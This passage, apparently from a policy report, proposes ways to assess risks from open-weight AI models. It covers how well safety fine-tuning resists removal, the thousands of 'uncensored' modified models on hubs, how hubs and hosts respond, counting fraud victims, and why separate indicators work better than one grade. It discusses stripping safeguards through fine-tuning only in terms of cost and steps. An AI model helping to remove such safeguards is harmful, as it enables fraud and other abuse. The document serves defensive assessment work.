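The unit used to measure resistance to fine-tuning also matters. Researchers who develop defences often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best fail after several hundred fine-tuning steps. These results may be closer than they appear, because one step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples.

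Neither number measures how hard the attack is. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Reporting the money, time and skill required would be more useful. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. Assessors could report the least capable group that managed to remove the safeguards, and should also state whether an altered copy is already online.

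### Modified models and their use

Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* puts the number of open-weight models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000. The Hugging Face counts discussed earlier ranged from about 3,500 to 8,600, depending on the date and the definition. An assessment would need one definition, preferably based on how a model behaves rather than what its uploader calls it.

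Testing every modified model is impractical, and Casper and colleagues list it among the field's open problems. Random sampling would help. If testers randomly picked 200 of the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found, and 160 complied with most harmful requests, they could estimate that between about 74% and 86% of all the originals would do so. A sample that favoured frequently downloaded models would better reflect what people use, since a few accounts are responsible for most downloads.

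Sampling from a list of "uncensored" models misses those without that label. Researchers can sometimes infer a model's ancestry from its weights alone, which Casper and colleagues call heritage inference. Comparing every pair among the 11,635 originals and repackaged copies in 10a Labs' count would take about 68 million comparisons. Comparing each one with 50 popular base models would take only about 580,000, and would be more useful because it would show which release the model came from.

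Current methods for tracing a model's ancestry work poorly on blends of several models and on models whose origin someone has disguised. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but compression or fine-tuning can make it undetectable. Testers also can't tell from ancestry whether a model's safeguards have survived, so they would still have to run a sample of models.

Use is harder to measure than numbers. Hubs, hosts and catalogues such as Ollama's could publish rough monthly totals of distinct users instead of raw downloads. Tse and colleagues also suggest indirect monitoring, such as using patterns of abuse on closed services to infer what people do with similar downloaded models. This could reveal new kinds of misuse but wouldn't reliably show how common they are, because some offenders self-host models to avoid the services that would supply the data.

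A drop in the number of models on one hub could also be misleading, since the models may have moved to another site, as some did after Civitai's ban.

### Hubs, hosting firms and application makers

Tse and colleagues argue that companies that distribute and run open-weight models need their own internal rules and oversight. They also warn that a developer's use restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads an altered version of a model.

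An assessor could test this conduct directly. Researchers could use ordinary accounts to report a random sample of rule-breaking models to a hub and time the response. They could also send an agreed set of harmful requests to hosting firms and record how many requests each firm blocked and whether it suspended the account. Application makers could show whether they repeated safety tests after fine-tuning a model.

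Assessors can't judge a hub by its number of removals alone, though a company might prefer to publish that figure. If one hub removes 900 of 10,000 rule-breaking models and another removes 90 of 100, the first has removed ten times as many, but it still has 9,100 available and the second has ten. Assessors would also need to count mistaken removals, or a hub could get a perfect result by deleting every model that security researchers use.

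### Harm counted where it falls

A fraud victim's loss is the same whichever model the fraudster used, so assessors who count victims don't have to trace each output to a developer. Their count also includes harm from self-hosted and unknown models.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce STABL, a nonprofit research organisation that plans to measure specific harms and benefits of AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend entirely on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them. Measuring benefits matters because a count of victims won't include the attacks that a hospital stopped with an open-weight model.

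An assessment could start with police and bank records, but these depend on people reporting fraud. If a publicity campaign persuades more victims to report it, recorded fraud rises even when actual fraud doesn't. Regular surveys of a random sample of the population avoid some of this problem, although people may still be embarrassed to admit they were deceived.

Counting harm this way also doesn't show how much of it AI caused. Fraud could rise because of a recession or a new payment app. The cause may not matter much to a bank deciding how to protect its customers, but it would matter to a government deciding whether to restrict open-weight models. The government would need to combine the harm data with other evidence, such as tests of what the models can do.

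For rare disasters, the count may stay at zero until it is too late. Defences against scams can improve as the scams appear, but Transformer's *The quest to build better defenses for AI risks* explains why this doesn't work for an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions of people. Even five years without such an attack would be weak reassurance, because it would only rule out, with 95% confidence, an average rate above about one every 20 months.

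### Readiness

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences against AI risks. RAND (2026) defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and proposes making it the central goal of AI policy.

That definition is too broad to measure. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* drew on the views of more than 50 experts, who couldn't entirely agree on what the term meant. People who manage backups took it to mean restoring a system after an AI agent had deleted something, while governance staff took it to mean having proof for regulators. ITPro also observes that a written policy shows that a business intends to govern its AI systems, but not that it can.

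Assessors could avoid much of this disagreement by measuring the response to one threat at a time. For software flaws, they could record how many days hospitals take to install an urgent fix, and compare this with the few months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. For pandemics, they could estimate how many people would be infected before anyone noticed. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, for example, analyses genetic material in wastewater to look for pathogens that other systems would miss. Assessors could also measure whether companies that make DNA check the sequences customers order, a defence that Tse and colleagues mention.

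Averages would be misleading here. If 900 of 1,000 hospitals install a fix within a week, attackers can still target the other 100. Organisations that volunteer for a drill are probably better prepared than those that don't, so assessors would need to test a random sample and report the slowest results along with the typical one.

Readiness can also get worse while defenses stay the same. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. A power company that gives an AI agent control of more equipment has more to defend, even if its security team is as good as before.

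Tse and colleagues argue that readiness also affects whether a release is acceptable. Readiness varies between countries, but published weights reach all of them at once. A developer in a well-defended country might reasonably consider a release tolerable at home and still expose people elsewhere to serious risk.

### Why not combine them into one grade?

A single grade is a composite index, which the OECD says is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators. But the OECD also warns that people often misread such indexes because they can't see what went into them.

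Suppose an assessor gives a country 90 out of 100 for the safety of its models, 80 for modified models, 85 for hubs and hosts, 75 for low levels of harm and 10 for readiness. The average is 68, which seems fairly good even though the country could barely respond to an attack. Raising the models' score from 90 to 100 would add two points to the average, as would raising readiness from 10 to 20.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) covers other ways to combine scores, including the geometric mean. Multiplying the five scores and taking the fifth root gives 54. This result rises most when points are added to the lowest score. Raising readiness to 20 would bring it to 62, while raising the models' score to 100 would bring it only to 55. The assessor could also use the lowest score, 10, as the overall result, but then progress on the other four scores wouldn't change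 it.

No formula solves the problem of missing data. If the country stopped measuring its readiness and the assessor averaged the remaining four scores, its result would rise from 68 to 82.5. Entering a zero instead would treat the missing score as proof of failure. Missing data is a serious problem for AI because nobody knows how many people use modified models on their own machines.

Investors already have experience with combined scores of this kind in ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Rating agencies often disagree about the same company. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) studied six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* and attributed 56% of the divergence to measuring the same thing differently, 38% to covering different things and only 6% to giving them different weights.

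The percentages may differ for AI ratings, but the result suggests that settling on the right weights would do little to make raters agree. They would need to publish the underlying data and explain how they measured each item. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave the company in specific categories. Separate teams could reduce this effect if they assessed models, hubs and readiness without seeing one another's results.

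In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects ESG raters to keep disagreeing because ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome. Investors can check whether a borrower with a good credit rating repaid its debts. AI safety is more like ESG, since there is no obvious way to combine stolen savings, fake nudes and the chance of a pandemic into one measure.

Agreement between raters isn't always desirable either. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a standard ESG rating because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. But they find useful information in the existing scores, so ratings can have value even when raters disagree.

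Assessors would do better to publish five separate sets of results than a single national grade. Each set would have a date, a margin of error and an estimate of how much of the field it covers. It would also show the worst result next to the typical one and mark missing data as "unknown". A hospital could then look up how quickly its peers install fixes, and a legislator could see which companies respond slowly to reports, though the results would be harder for a newspaper to put in a headline.

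### One harm: impersonation fraud

A criminal could copy a woman's voice from a video she posted, then use it to phone her father and ask for money. The table shows invented results for this kind of fraud in one country over two years.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that can convincingly copy a voice from ten seconds of speech | 12 | 30 |
| People using such models without any check that the speaker agreed | Unknown | Unknown |
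| Typical time for a host to close a reported account | 9 days | 2 days |
| Adults who lost money to an impersonator, per 100,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Banks that delay suspicious payments and phone the customer | 40% | 80% |

To fill in the first row, testers could play copied voices over a phone line to people who know the speaker. A general capability threshold would probably miss many voice generators, since a good one may be useless at coding or science. Testers should give no credit for watermarks on an open-weight model, because users can leave them out. A fraudster may also use a language model to write the script, so testers would need to assess language models separately.

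The second row is unknown because much of the use is private. Hubs could report how many people download voice models, but most of those people may be making audiobooks or restoring the speech of someone who has lost it. The third row covers only criminals who use a hosted service, and faster action against them might push some to host models themselves.

Researchers would estimate the number of victims from a survey. They would ask people whether someone had pretended to be a person or organisation they trusted, not whether the voice was artificial, because victims often can't tell. The survey would have to be large to detect a change from one year to the next. Among 10,000 adults, researchers would expect about 50 victims in the first year and 40 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 100,000, the expected numbers would be about 500 and 400, a drop that would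 rarely occur by chance.

In this example, the tools became more common while the number of victims fell, plausibly because of the banks' new checks. To test this explanation, researchers could compare banks that introduced the checks early with similar banks that introduced them late. If losses fell mainly at the early adopters, the government would have good grounds for making the checks compulsory. It would have had no reason to look at banks if it had relied on company grades alone.

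The right response would depend on the pattern. If losses rose even though most banks had checks, investigators might find that criminals had moved to a payment method the checks didn't cover. If reported accounts stayed open for weeks, pressuring hosting firms might help more than testing the leading developers' models again.

### Privacy, cost and dangerous lists

None of the five measures requires monitoring people's own computers, which would destroy the privacy that leads many people to self-host. Hubs could release rounded totals without naming users, and surveys could protect respondents' privacy.

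One established survey method uses a coin toss to protect respondents' privacy. Researchers ask people who self-host models whether they have used one with its safeguards removed, and each person secretly tosses a coin before answering. Those who get heads say yes, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so a yes reveals little about any individual. If 53% say yes, about 50 points came from heads. The other three came from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 6%. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise, and with 2,000 people it could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. Criminals are also unlikely to take part, so some private misuse would go undetected until it harmed someone.

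The burden on developers is a more practical obstacle. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends comparing how much each evaluation reveals with how much it burdens the developer. If two are equally effective, regulators should choose the less burdensome one. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* lists computing, development effort and disruption to a company's systems among the burdens. Irregular's business is testing models and its chief executive is one of the paper's authors, so it has a commercial interest in how regulators make these choices.

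Some of the tests are fairly cheap to run. At the prices the UK AI Security Institute reported, ten attempts at its simulated company network cost about $460 with GLM-5.2, so the same test on 100 similarly priced models would cost about $46,000. Skilled staff and attempts to remove safeguards would probably cost far more. Testers could save money by repeating only the affected tests after a significant change to a model, as Tse and colleagues advise developers to do. Governments could also add questions to existing crime surveys instead of starting new ones.

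Most small developers would fall below the capability bar. For models well behind the frontier, Tse and colleagues recommend simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and the community. If a small developer's model clears the bar, it should get the full tests, because the danger doesn't depend on the size of the company. If the weights are public, the assessor can run these tests without the developer's help. A small team may not have the resources for a public dispute over a mistaken result, so the assessor should let it see the findings and reply before publication.

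The hardest objection is that a public list of weakly guarded models would also help people who want to misuse them. For models already advertised as uncensored, the list would help them little, because anyone can find those models with a search. It could help them much more by revealing that an obscure model is unusually good at a dangerous task, or that a particular host never bans anyone.

Assessors could therefore publish more detail about some dangers than others. They could name models that fail ordinary refusal tests, since businesses and parents need to know. If a host does nothing about harmful requests, they could warn it privately and name it after a fixed period, which would give it a reason to act. For biological tools and the most dangerous modified models, they could publish only totals and give the names to hubs and trusted officials, much as RAND plans to do with its index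 of biological tools. Outsiders couldn't check those results, so a second group of testers with access to the names should repeat a sample of the tests.
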